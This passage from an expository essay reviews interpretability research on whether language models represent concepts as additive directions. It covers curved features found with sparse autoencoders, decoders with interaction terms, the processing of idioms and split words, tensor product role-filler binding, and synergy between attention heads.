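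The method also checks that each group's activity varies in only a few dimensions, because mutual exclusion alone isn't enough to show a curve. Labels for unordered alternatives, such as breeds of dog, would exclude each other too, but a large set of them would usually fail this check.

On the artificial data, the method recovered the original shapes. In Llama, it found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for how much error or imprecision a scientific text describes. But the comparison with other ways of grouping atoms covered only three concepts, with three atoms each. Grouping atoms by conditional co-activation, or how often one is active when another is, worked about as well as the Ising model. Grouping by similar direction failed in this test, although Engels and colleagues had used it to find the circle of days. Bhalla and colleagues themselves call grouping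 atoms "a workaround, not a solution". *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary from Goodfire, where much of the team works, says that new autoencoder designs for finding manifolds are under way.

One alternative is to learn the groups from the start. Dalili and Mahdavi trained an autoencoder on GPT-2 whose dictionary consists of groups of six directions. It selects which groups to activate but doesn't penalise the use of several directions within a group. For ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, countries and colours, they tested whether the group that best detected a family could also identify the member. It did so 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the best ordinary autoencoder, which could use up to six directions. The groups preserved slightly less of GPT-2's predictive performance (98.7%, against 99.6–99.7%). Written explanations also predicted the groups' activity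 slightly less well (83.2%, against 86.3–88.4%), perhaps because one description has to cover several related values, such as all the months.

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, instead use units that can add up squared projections. In the example of the week, the squares of a day's two coordinates always sum to 1 (for Tuesday, 0.62² + 0.78² ≈ 1), so a single unit could respond equally to all seven days. No direction in the plane can do this, because the projections of the seven days onto any direction average zero. Someone could label this unit "day of the week" and read the particular day from the two directions inside it. But squaring discards the sign, so these units can't distinguish an activation vector from its negative.

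### Unstable dictionaries and weak steering

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations often learn different atoms. Lewis Smith thought this instability would count against the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues offer a geometric explanation: many arrangements of atoms cover a curve equally well. For example, if eight evenly spaced atoms cover a continuous circle, rotating them all by 20 degrees gives eight different atoms that reconstruct it just as accurately.

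They found some support for this. When they compared different autoencoders for Llama, the atoms' directions matched poorly, but the codes for points on a particular manifold matched well. Dooms and colleagues likewise found that bilinear autoencoders trained under different assumptions recovered the same subspace with different dictionaries. Neither result shows that curvature causes most of the instability. If it does, atoms for concepts that are single directions should reappear across training runs, and the unstable atoms should mostly lie on curves. If both kinds are equally unstable, something other than curvature must be responsible.

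To illustrate why steering can be weak, suppose a researcher wants to change Monday to Thursday and adds the Thursday atom to the activation vector. At strength 1, the result is (0.10, 0.43), which is less than half the normal distance from the centre and midway between Tuesday and Wednesday. At strength 2, the nearest day is Thursday. The resulting day can therefore depend on the intervention's strength, whereas moving the point around the circle would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday in order.

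Curvature could well explain some steering failures, but Bhalla and colleagues moved activations along the curves without comparing the results with those of adding single atoms. Distance from the centre may also matter less than they suggest, since Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. Steering can also fail for reasons unrelated to curves, for example if another part of the network holds a copy of the same information.

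### Curved but still additive

A circle is a whole in one sense, because a reader needs both coordinates to tell the days apart in a useful way. But the coordinates don't interact as the parts of a face might. The vector for a day is its first coordinate times one direction plus its second coordinate times another, and each direction contributes in the same way whatever the other coordinate is. The coordinates do constrain each other, since a first coordinate of 0.62 allows only 0.78 or −0.78 for the second. This constraint limits which points occur, but γ is still zero.

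The coordinates also aren't parts of a day in the way that eyes are parts of a face. Combining Tuesday's first coordinate with Thursday's second can't be expected to produce another day, whereas swapping mouths between monkey faces, as Waidmann and colleagues did, still produces a face.

Bhalla and colleagues propose a sum of manifolds with a separate term for each concept, so the concepts combine additively however curved the manifolds are. Circular features are therefore evidence against the claim that every concept is one direction, but they leave open whether concepts interact. To show an interaction, a researcher would have to find that changing the day moves the activation vector differently depending on, say, the month.

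Interactions can still come in when a network calculates with a circle. Moving b degrees forward from a day at angle a gives a first coordinate of

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

Adding days on a circle involves multiplying the starting day's coordinates by those of the number of days to add. Engels and colleagues cite earlier studies in which small networks, trained only on this kind of arithmetic, used circles to calculate the answer. For such a network, labels for the days would identify the starting day but not the multiplication that produces the answer.

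### Adding interactions to the autoencoder

Some researchers have changed the decoder so that atoms can interact. The motivating example in *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) is that "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" and anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". The method adds two corrections to the autoencoder's reconstruction. One is another weighted sum of the active atoms, and the other uses the products of their strengths, so that a pair can contribute something that neither atom contributes alone.

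In OpenLLaMA-3B, training these corrections together with the autoencoder lowered the reconstruction error by 41.3%, from 0.275 to 0.162. This is weak evidence for interactions, because the corrections include a second weighted sum as well as products, and a weighted sum is still a sum of directions. In an earlier version, which added the corrections to an already trained autoencoder, the weighted sum accounted for 95.5% of the correction and the products for 4.5%.

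Claflin also replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how much its next-word predictions changed. In the jointly trained version, the weighted sum alone reduced this change by 50.9%, the products alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. Adding the products to the weighted sum therefore improved the reduction by only about one percentage point.

The most direct test of an interaction used formality and emotion. Claflin chose one of 7,500 learned "integration features" because it responded strongly to differences in these qualities, then set it to fixed values. The effect on formal and casual words depended on whether they were also emotional (F = 5.06, p = 0.027). The test covered one selected feature in one model, so the finding needs replication. The texts that activated such features most strongly didn't help to interpret them, because they were often just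 the word "that" or a closing bracket.

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, tested a similar idea on four models with up to 2 billion parameters. Their decoder includes terms for pairs and triples of atoms. In their main example, a "star" atom and a "coffee" atom together produce a contribution for "Starbucks", so the dictionary doesn't need a separate atom for the company.

If interactions made up much of the activations, these extra terms should have improved the reconstructions. In the 12 comparisons with ordinary autoencoders, the error rose slightly in seven, fell slightly in three and stayed the same in two. However, the single best atom for a topic or sentiment classified texts about 8 percentage points better on average. The strength of the learned interactions was almost unrelated to how often two atoms were active together (a correlation of 0.06), so the pair terms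 weren't just recording common combinations.

The share of interactions that are meaningful is less certain. Koromilas and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate 70,000 pairs for how well the interaction matched the combined concept, and 12% scored above 0.9. They also tried steering GPT-2 towards 27 combined concepts, such as the Keystone pipeline from "Canada" and "oil". Their atoms did better than an ordinary autoencoder's for 21 of the 27. But they steered by adding only the two atoms' own directions, without the pair term, so this test shows that the directions had improved but doesn't show that the interaction affects GPT-2.

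Even an accurate pair term would describe only the activation vector, not how GPT-2 computed it. The model may have learned "Starbucks" as a name and retrieved its meaning directly, without multiplying "star" and "coffee". The product in the decoder would then be a compact description of the result.

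## Idioms and multi-token words in language models

Idioms are the closest counterpart in language to a whole that its parts don't predict. The words in "kick the bucket" don't suggest dying, whereas "star" and "coffee" at least suggest "Starbucks". *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis* (2026) describes idioms as a tension between a holistic, figurative reading and the literal meanings of the words.

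The test with the four faces works for idioms too. We can make three more sentences from "He kicked the bucket" by replacing "kicked" with "booted", "bucket" with "pail", or both. Only the original can mean that he died. If a unit has a value of 1 for that meaning and 0 otherwise, changing "pail" to "bucket" raises its value by 1 after "kicked" but not after "booted", so the two words interact. Any model that handles the idiom correctly must compute this interaction somewhere. A single ReLU could compute it, like the hidden unit in the staircase network that was active only when both switches were up.

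Many phrases are compositional, meaning that their parts predict the whole. A brown dog, for example, is a dog that is brown. But a single word split into several tokens can be as unpredictable from its parts as an idiom. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of "patrolling", made of "pat" and "rolling", and "northeastern", which Llama 2 receives as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Language models therefore routinely have to work out meanings that the individual tokens don't predict.

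### Predicting a phrase from its parts

To measure how compositional a phrase is, researchers try to predict its vector from the vectors of its parts. Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, did this for 823,000 English phrases and four early transformers, including BERT and GPT-2. They divided each phrase in two according to its grammar and fitted

phrase ≈ α₁ × left part + α₂ × right part + β

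The closer the prediction is to the phrase's actual vector, the higher the phrase's compositionality score.

Cosine similarity can overstate how well a prediction fits when a model's vectors all point in nearly the same direction. For one version of RoBERTa's vectors, the similarity between the predicted and actual phrase vectors was 0.9995, where 1 is a perfect match, but the vector for the left part alone scored 0.9985. Liu and Neubig therefore compared the prediction's distance from the right phrase with its distance from a random one. For BERT, with vectors averaged over tokens, the distance from the right phrase was 21% of the distance from a random one.

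Even that figure is weaker evidence for additivity than it seems. The right part alone reached 22%, perhaps because it often contains most of the words, as in "in" plus "American romance". An average over a phrase's tokens is also bound to resemble a weighted sum of the averages for its parts. A small nonlinear network could have learned interactions between the parts but did no better (23%), which is stronger evidence for additivity.

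Three people rated about a thousand idioms and ordinary phrases for compositionality, and their ratings correlated weakly or not at all with the models' scores (−0.05 to 0.19). When Liu and Neubig paired idioms with ordinary phrases of similar grammar and frequency, the best model gave the idiom the lower score only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Part of this mismatch may come from the measure, which used only the last layer. In *Semantics of Multiword Expressions in Transformer-Based Models*, Miletić and Schulte im Walde (2024) report that they got a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings of noun compounds by comparing the compounds with their contexts in BERT's early layers. Results were worse on a stricter test of whether, for example, "eager beaver" is closer to "hardworking person" than to "impatient rodent". In *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, He,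 Garcia and colleagues (2024) found that the widely used models they tested didn't represent such differences accurately.

Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, measured interactions directly. They ran a model with both words of a pair present, with only one of them, and with neither, then calculated

interaction = ‖both − first only − second only + neither‖ / ‖both‖

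where each term is the model's prediction for another word nearby. If the two words' effects simply add up, the result is zero. In BERT, words in the same fixed expression interacted more than other pairs at the same distance. In GPT-2, this was true only when the words were further apart and further from the predicted word. Surprisingly, pieces of a single word interacted less than average in BERT. Singhvi and colleagues think this is because BERT can guess a missing piece from the rest.

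Results vary among newer models. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) tested six models on 3,432 words that the models can receive either whole ("limit") or in two pieces ("li" and "mit"). They added the vectors of the two pieces, rotated the sums to align them with whole-word vectors, and checked whether the nearest whole word was the right one. This worked well for Gemma 2 and Aya. In the two Llama 3 models it worked only moderately, and only before the first layer, unless the model processed both pieces together. In every model, words with meaningful parts, such as "hotpot", were matched correctly more often than words like "limit". A match only requires the right word to be nearer than the others, so similar spelling might be enough, and the test could miss a large γ.

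### Eight idioms in Gemma 2

Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, traced how Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, computes the figurative meanings of eight English idioms. For "a piece of cake", Gomes compared the model's vectors at the last word of "That was a piece of cake", of altered versions such as "That was a slice of cake", and of the paraphrase "That was easy". By layer 4, the idiom's vector had a similarity of about 0.6 to the paraphrase's, while the altered versions' vectors stayed below about 0.45.

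Gomes then used path patching to identify the components responsible. As the model processed the idiom, Gomes replaced what one component passed to another with what it had passed when the model processed an altered version. The connection stayed in the circuit if this changed the similarity to "That was easy" by more than a threshold, usually 0.004 to 0.008. The effect is normally measured in the model's final output, but Gomes measured it in a middle layer because the next word may not show how the model interpreted the idiom. Gomes also kept connections that worked against the figurative meaning, and combined the circuits from four alterations of each idiom. The analysis covers how words influence one another through attention, but not what the perceptrons do at each position.

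Words influenced one another mostly in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning emerged in layers 3 to 5. Nearly all of this happened at the last word, where the whole idiom is available. A few attention heads mattered for several idioms. The table shows how much the similarity to the paraphrase fell when Gomes patched each one:

| Idiom | Layer 1, head 2 | Layer 1, head 3 | Layer 1, head 5 | Layer 2, head 0 |
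|---|---|---|---|---|
| kicked the bucket | – | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| a piece of cake | – | – | 0.15 | – |
| hit the sack | – | 0.02 | – | 0.15 |
| rocket science | 0.03 | – | 0.02 | – |
| missed the boat | 0.03 | – | – | 0.09 |
| pulling your leg | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.11 |
| under the weather | 0.16 | – | – | 0.14 |
| faced the music | – | 0.09 | – | 0.09 |

Gomes calls these "idiom heads". The one in layer 2 contributed to six of the eight idioms, so it might seem to respond to a general sign that a word belongs to an idiom. To test this, Gomes looked at its attention scores, which multiply a query from the idiom's last word by a key from its first:

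| | kicked | hit |
|---|---|---|
| bucket | 72 | 50 |
| sack | 14 | 81 |

Replacing "bucket" with "sack" lowers the score by 58 after "kicked" and raises it by 31 after "hit", so the effect depends strongly on the verb and favours pairs that form idioms. Across four idioms, matching pairs scored between 70 and 81 and mismatched pairs between 0 and 50. Attention grows exponentially with these scores, so the difference is large. Each idiom therefore seems to have its own direction in this head, and explaining the head requires a list of word pairs as well as the label "idiom head". A general idiom direction could still exist elsewhere in the model.

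Earlier processing also makes the words of an idiom attend to each other more, which Gomes calls augmented reception. When Gomes changed only "piece" to "chunk", another head in layer 2 computed a different enough query for "cake" to affect the figurative meaning, though this head's overall contribution was small (0.02). The word "cake" itself had not changed, so the difference must have come from information about "piece" that earlier layers had added to the vector for "cake". In "kicked the bucket", changing "the" to "a" altered the query for "bucket" in the main idiom head, which attends strongly to "kicked". One word can therefore change how much a second word affects a third, and a test with isolated pairs of words would miss this.

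Gomes tested only eight idioms in one model and chose the thresholds partly by judgement. Other models may work differently. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B organise linguistic information quite differently, despite being the same size. Similarity to a paraphrase also shows only that the figurative meaning can be read out, not that Gemma uses it.

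### Two meanings at once

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, tested Llama 3.2 1B on 245 idioms. They gave the model sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so", where "old" or "sick" would fit the figurative meaning and "angry" or "mad" the literal one. When they replaced layer 1's attention output at the idiom with its average over all the idioms, the probability of figurative continuations fell by 0.30 and that of literal ones rose by 0.16.

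They then copied activations from the early perceptrons and 20 attention heads into a run on "He would kick the container because he was so". On average, the probability of figurative continuations rose by 0.17 and that of literal ones fell by 0.29. Copying from random components changed each probability by less than 0.01. The size of the effect varied a lot between idioms, but the model clearly uses what these components produce.

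The literal meaning remains, however. In the middle layers, the figurative meaning reaches the output mainly through the word after the idiom ("because"), while a more direct route from the idiom carries mostly the literal meaning. A preceding sentence about a vending machine that kept his coins weakens the figurative meaning from the earliest layers. So a list of active units could correctly include both "die" and "kick a container", but a reader would still need to know how the model weighs them.

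Information that researchers can read out of a model may also have little influence on its answers. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested 12 models on questions such as whether a trenchcoat is a coat (yes) and whether a turncoat is (no). The models' internal vectors distinguished such cases better than chance, but the accuracy of their answers ranged from 45% to 96%, and in all four model families the largest version did worse than the basic one. Dhar and colleagues didn't intervene on the vectors, so their results don't show why the answers were wrong.

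### Assembling words and names

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the current token and the ones before it. At the last token of a split word or a name, the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers. In "Star Wars", for example, probes applied to the vector at "Wars" soon fail to identify "Star" as the previous token, or even "Wars" as the current one. They call this token erasure and suggest that the model replaces information about the individual tokens with a representation of the whole word or name. But a linear probe can also fail because the information is still present in a form it can't detect.

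They also used erasure to search for token sequences that a model processes as single units. In 500 Wikipedia articles, they found about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2, of which 44.9% were split words or names. The search found under 2% of the split words in the articles, so erasure is an unreliable way to find them.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as one token and split them into pieces (for example, "cats" into "ca" and "ts"). To test whether the model represented the whole word, they compared the vector at the last piece with the input vector of every token in the vocabulary. By layer 15, the closest match was the original word more than 80% of the time. In these cases, the model had combined the pieces into a representation of the whole word with its own direction, which a researcher could label "cats".

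Words that the tokenizer always splits have no such vector to compare with. To test these words, Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at each word's last piece and inserted it into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the right word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector led the model to produce the right word.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how the model constructs these wholes. They also split words that Llama 2 7B normally receives whole, and some splits worked better than others. From "po" and "or" the model builds nearly the same vector as for "poor", but from "err" and "or" it fails to build "error". When they copied the output of layer 1's attention at "or" from a successful word into a failed one, the result moved 53% of the way towards the successful word. They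 then used pairs with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food" split after "fo". Copying the attention output now closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the perceptron's output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings information about the first piece, and the perceptron combines it with the last. Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in all 12 models they tested. (Some attention heads also had more effect together than the sum of their separate effects.)

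The perceptron is nonlinear, so the pieces could well interact there, although copying its output doesn't measure how much. Kaplan and colleagues think perceptrons retrieve stored words. Busigin and Pinter reject the idea of an all-or-nothing lookup, because scaling the perceptron's output up or down changed the result smoothly. But this would probably happen with a lookup too, since its output can also be scaled. Gradually changing the perceptron's input would be a better test.

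A single direction in layer 2 also predicted whether the model would successfully assemble a word. Given one success and one failure, it ranked them correctly about 94% of the time. Labeling this direction "word assembled" would be accurate, but the label wouldn't identify the word or explain how the model built it. The method requires words that the model can also receive whole, so rare words and most names may work differently.

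There is good evidence that models use these wholes. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified some attention heads that copy whole words and others that copy one token at a time. Disabling the whole-word heads in Llama 2 7B made it worse at translating and producing synonyms, but not at exact copying. Disabling the single-token heads left the model unable to copy nonsense text. With 32 of these heads disabled, it paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated exactly. As with idioms, the model can use the whole and still access its parts by another route.

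### Idioms and faces

The parallel with face perception is an analogy, and experiments on idioms provide no evidence about how people or vision networks process faces. The figurative meaning of an idiom is a convention, so a model has to learn each one separately, and a language has few enough idioms to list individually. But facial features can combine in far too many ways to list, and the composite face effect also occurs with faces people have never seen.

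A closer parallel would require an experiment like the composite task. Researchers could test whether a model is worse at using the literal meaning of "bucket" after "kicked the" than after "painted the", and whether the difference shrinks when other words separate "kicked" from "bucket", much as the composite task misaligns the halves of a face. Even if the model showed this pattern, the causes could be different, since a composite effect can arise from separate codes for the two halves.

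Idioms and split words provide evidence that attention and perceptrons in transformers can combine parts that predict little by themselves into a whole that researchers can read out and that the model uses. Vision transformers have the same components, so their design doesn't prevent them from combining eyes and mouths in the same way.

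## Role–filler binding and joint information in language models

A model can learn idioms one at a time, but it can't learn word order that way, because most of the sentences it processes are new. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, so a model that only added word vectors would represent them identically. If "dog" is (1, 2) and "man" is (3, 1), both sums are (4, 3) before adding the vector for "bites", which is the same in both sentences.

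Smolensky (1990) proposed a solution called the tensor product representation. Each word, or filler, has a vector, and so does each role that a word can play, such as subject or object. To bind a word to a role, we multiply every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector. The sentence is the sum of the results:

sentence = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Here f is a filler, r is its role, and ⊗ stands for the multiplication. If the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1), the two sentences come out like this:

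| | "Dog bites man" | "Man bites dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | dog ⊗ subject = (1, 1, 2, 2) | man ⊗ subject = (3, 3, 1, 1) |
| Object | man ⊗ object = (3, −3, 1, −1) | dog ⊗ object = (1, −1, 2, −2) |
| Sum | (4, −2, 3, 1) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

The first and third numbers are the plain sum, 4 and 3. The second and fourth encode who bites whom. We can also recover the words. In the first sentence, the average of the first two numbers is 1 and the average of the last two is 2, so the subject is (1, 2), or "dog". Half the difference within each pair gives (3, 1), so the object is "man". This kind of readout uses only weighted sums and is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

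### What connectionists called holistic

Around 1990, connectionists, who modelled the mind with neural networks, were arguing with critics such as Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. The critics held that a network could handle structured thought only by implementing an ordinary symbol system. Some connectionists hoped to show that a network could process a sentence without taking it apart as a symbol system would.

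Pollack's *Implications of Recursive Distributed Representations* (1988) described fixed-length vectors that can hold structures of any size. His network learned to compress two vectors into one of the same length and to restore the originals. It could compress "bites" and "man" into one vector, then compress that vector together with "dog". David Chalmers used such compressed vectors to train a second network, which turned the vector for an active sentence directly into the vector for its passive form, without unpacking the sentence and rearranging its words. The second network also succeeded on sentences outside its training set.

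"Holistic" in this literature describes an operation on a whole vector at once. Such an operation can work on a code that is a plain sum of parts. In the table above, changing the signs of the second and fourth numbers turns "dog bites man" into "man bites dog". The same step works for any two nouns without extracting either of them. Chalmers's result therefore doesn't show that the parts interact in the sense of γ.

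Robert Hadley later examined six connectionist models of this period, including those of Pollack, Chalmers and Smolensky. He found no clear demonstration that any of them could handle a word in a grammatical position where it hadn't appeared in training.

### Fitting products to trained networks

Smolensky's products were a proposal for how networks could represent structure. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks arrive at something equivalent through training. They begin by guessing which fillers and roles an input contains. They then fit

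W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

to the network's own vectors, adjusting the filler vectors, the role vectors, the matrix W and the constant b until the two match as closely as possible. W can stretch, rotate and resize the sum, so the products needn't be visible in individual neurons. Finally, they put the fitted vector in place of the network's own and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

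The first tests used small networks that reverse lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, all ten copies of the network answered correctly at least 99.98% of the time using the fitted vectors. The fit was poor when all letters had the same role, which is a plain sum. The position roles also worked in four network designs for copying lists and for interleaving their two ends, with average accuracies of at least 97.3%.

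The number of adjustable values alone doesn't explain this success. A scheme that identified each letter by its neighbours did worse despite having 729 roles instead of 21. And when the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, so that their original order didn't matter, the plain sum fitted well.

McCoy and colleagues then studied seven large language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They fitted products to the vector at the full stop after a sentence, and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from the model's real vector. When given the fitted vectors instead, the decoder reconstructed simple subject–verb–object sentences perfectly. On more complex sentences, it was more accurate with the fitted vectors than with the real ones (96% versus 71% in the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI).

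McCoy and colleagues think that the models implement the product structure imperfectly and that the fit corrects the errors. A less interesting explanation is that the fit, which receives the correct words and positions as input, supplies information that the real vector has lost. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a successful fit may contain more than the network does.

The decoder also wasn't part of any language model, so this test doesn't show that the models use the structure. A further experiment tested this in GPT-OSS on six tasks: arithmetic, logical syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three ways of rewriting sentences. At every layer, the researchers replaced the vectors for the varying part of the input with vectors built from role–filler pairs. In the best scheme, each token's vector held a pair for that token and for every earlier one, and the roles reflected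 the structure of the task. GPT-OSS was nearly as accurate with these substitutes as with its own vectors, and the largest gap was 2.36%, in arithmetic.

### Editing one word or one role

If the vectors are sums of pairs, subtracting one pair and adding another should produce the behaviour that goes with the new input. McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, and on average 90.3% of the edits had the intended effect. In one example, the input was −2 + 3 × −4, and they replaced the 3 with an 8 inside the model, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time.

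Other edits kept the word and changed its role. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS then behaved as if the input were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving an adjective worked 98.0% of the time, and moving a prepositional phrase worked 89.2%.

Each edit normally changed the vectors of many tokens, because in the fitted scheme later tokens also carry information about earlier ones. When the researchers edited only the target token, replacing a word still worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less often. So GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity largely at that word, but to spread information about how the words are arranged over many positions. Labelling the units at "polite" could therefore identify the adjective but miss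 part of what determines which noun it describes.

### Pairings the fit had never seen

A model might store word order without any products, by having a separate direction for "dog as subject", another for "dog as object", and so on. With 50,000 words and ten roles, it would need 500,000 directions, which McCoy and colleagues think is too many for a model to have learned. But Garg and colleagues proved that a layer can store a huge number of directions if few are active at once, so the number alone isn't enough to rule this out.

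Withholding some pairs while fitting the products gives better evidence. For example, the network was trained on lists with the letter C in third place, but that pair was left out of the fit. If the network used an unrelated direction for each pair, the vectors for C in other places would not help predict the missing one. In a list with three withheld pairs, the fit could then place the other letters correctly but could order these three only by chance, which would be right one time in six.

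The fits did far better than this for nearly all the networks, including the sentence vectors of all seven language models. The exceptions were one small transformer and GPT-OSS on arithmetic, the task with the largest gap in the earlier test. The researchers also ran the procedure on networks they had built by hand, and it generalised only for those with a shared rule for combining fillers and roles.

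This doesn't fully answer Hadley, who wanted models that could themselves handle words in new positions, because the pairings here were new only to the fit. McCoy and colleagues cite work by Kim and Linzen in which networks that had been trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. They suggest that a network may learn a systematic code for the combinations in its training data without extending it to others.

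### A sum of pairs

A tensor product representation is a very tidy decomposition. McCoy and colleagues quote Smolensky's remark that in such a code "the whole is literally the sum of the parts". If we change the subject of a sentence, the vector changes by the same amount whatever the object is, so γ is zero between the words of a sentence.

A word and its role do interact, however. Replacing "dog" with "man" changes the example vector by (2, 2, −1, −1) if the word is the subject and by (2, −2, −1, 1) if it is the object. The parts that add up are therefore pairs, such as "dog as subject", not single concepts. A researcher could use the first and third numbers to find directions for "dog" and "man" and label both correctly, but the same labels would be active for both sentences.

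Each role–filler pair has a fixed direction, so labels for pairs can work. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* demonstrates this with sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". It fits products to six models and uses each fit to construct a sparse autoencoder with one feature per pair, such as "actor as subject". On average, a feature was more active when its pair was present than when it was absent in 95% to nearly 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. Such a list of features is excellent for reading out who does what, but it omits the fact that "actor as subject" and "actor as object" share a vector for "actor".

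The Othello model described earlier has the same kind of hidden structure. Its linear probes use 192 directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) replaced these directions with 64 vectors for squares, three for states, and a map from the model's activations. The new probe reached the same 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters. A general-purpose compression of the 192 directions to about the same size reached only 85%, so the new probe's accuracy at that size comes from the structure of squares and states. The square vectors also partly recovered the board's layout, since about 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among them were its real neighbours. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the model itself multiplies square vectors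 by state vectors.

McCoy and colleagues similarly don't claim to explain how networks produce their vectors, and compare their work to describing a finished feather without explaining how feathers grow. People also have to supply the roles, which is much easier for arithmetic or simple sentences than for ordinary prose.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* reports that the products explained more than 90% of the variance in models designed to represent sentences, and more than 60% in general language models. The unexplained variance may be noise or information about something else. It may also contain interactions between words, which a model would need to represent an idiom. Researchers could look for these interactions by adding terms for particular pairs of subject and object and testing whether the terms improve predictions for new sentences.

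### Attention heads that carry information jointly

Another approach measures how the activity of different components is related, regardless of what their vectors represent. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, gave language models six kinds of prompts, from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue in which one character comforts another. Each model wrote a 100-token response. At every token, the researchers recorded the length (norm) of each attention head's output vector, producing a series of 100 numbers per head for each response.

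They then calculated how much information each pair of heads' current values carry about the pair's next values, and extracted the synergy and redundancy from this. They averaged each head's synergy and redundancy over all its partners, ranked the heads on each average, and subtracted one rank from the other.

The most synergistic heads were mainly in the middle layers, while redundancy dominated near the input and the output. This held for models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and for DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the researchers measured experts (blocks of which the model uses only a few for each token) instead of heads. In Pythia-1B, which has saved copies from throughout its training, the pattern was absent at the start and emerged gradually, so the transformer architecture alone doesn't produce it. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare this pattern with the human brain, where synergy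 is highest in regions far from the sensory and motor areas.

Switching heads off in order, starting with the most synergistic, changed the models' predictions more than switching heads off at random. Adding noise to a quarter of the heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems most when those heads were the most synergistic, less when they were chosen at random, and least when they were the most redundant.

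These heads are clearly important, but their synergy might not be the reason. Most of them are in the middle layers, whereas the random heads came from the whole model. Perhaps damage to the middle layers does more harm than damage elsewhere. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads from the same layers would separate the two explanations.

In their last experiment, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, updating only the most synergistic half of its heads, the most redundant half, or a random half. They ran each version five times. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, training the synergistic half worked best. The effect size (Hedges' g) was about 1.4 against the random half and about 5.0 against the redundant half. With supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate worked solutions, there was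 no significant difference.

Like Cohen's d, Hedges' g divides the difference between group averages by the spread within the groups, so a small but consistent improvement can produce a large value. If the standard deviation of accuracy between runs were half a percentage point, a g of 1.4 would be a gain of 0.7 points. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning favours general skills, which need synergy, while supervised training favours memorisation. The experiment used one small model, and the choice of layers could again explain part of the advantage.

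### From synergy to holism

A plain sum can be synergistic, so these results do not establish that the middle layers of language models process things as wholes. Suppose two switches are each up half the time, independently. Either switch alone gives 0.5 bits of information about how many are up, and the two together give 1.5 bits. Any measure with non-negative pieces therefore gives at least 0.5 bits of synergy. Yet a switch that is up adds one to the count regardless of the other switch's position, so there is no interaction.

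*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) uses a similar sum as its example of synergy. One step in a model's written reasoning computes 3x, the next computes 2y, and the answer is 3x + 2y. Neither step alone is enough to give the answer, although the answer is just their sum. The reverse can also happen. The units in the staircase network's hidden layer had no synergy, although the network had combined its inputs.

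Halder and colleagues measure information about the final answer, whereas Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measure the information two heads carry about their own activity at the next token. The second measure describes activity over time and needn't concern meaning, so high synergy between two heads doesn't show that they jointly represent a phrase, a plan or a face.

Using norms further weakens the link to meaning. In the example at the start of this section, the vectors for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" both have a length of √30. If a head produced these two vectors, the study would record the same number for both. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the norm is a simplification. They also left out the multilayer perceptrons, where Busigin and Pinter found models combining the pieces of split words.

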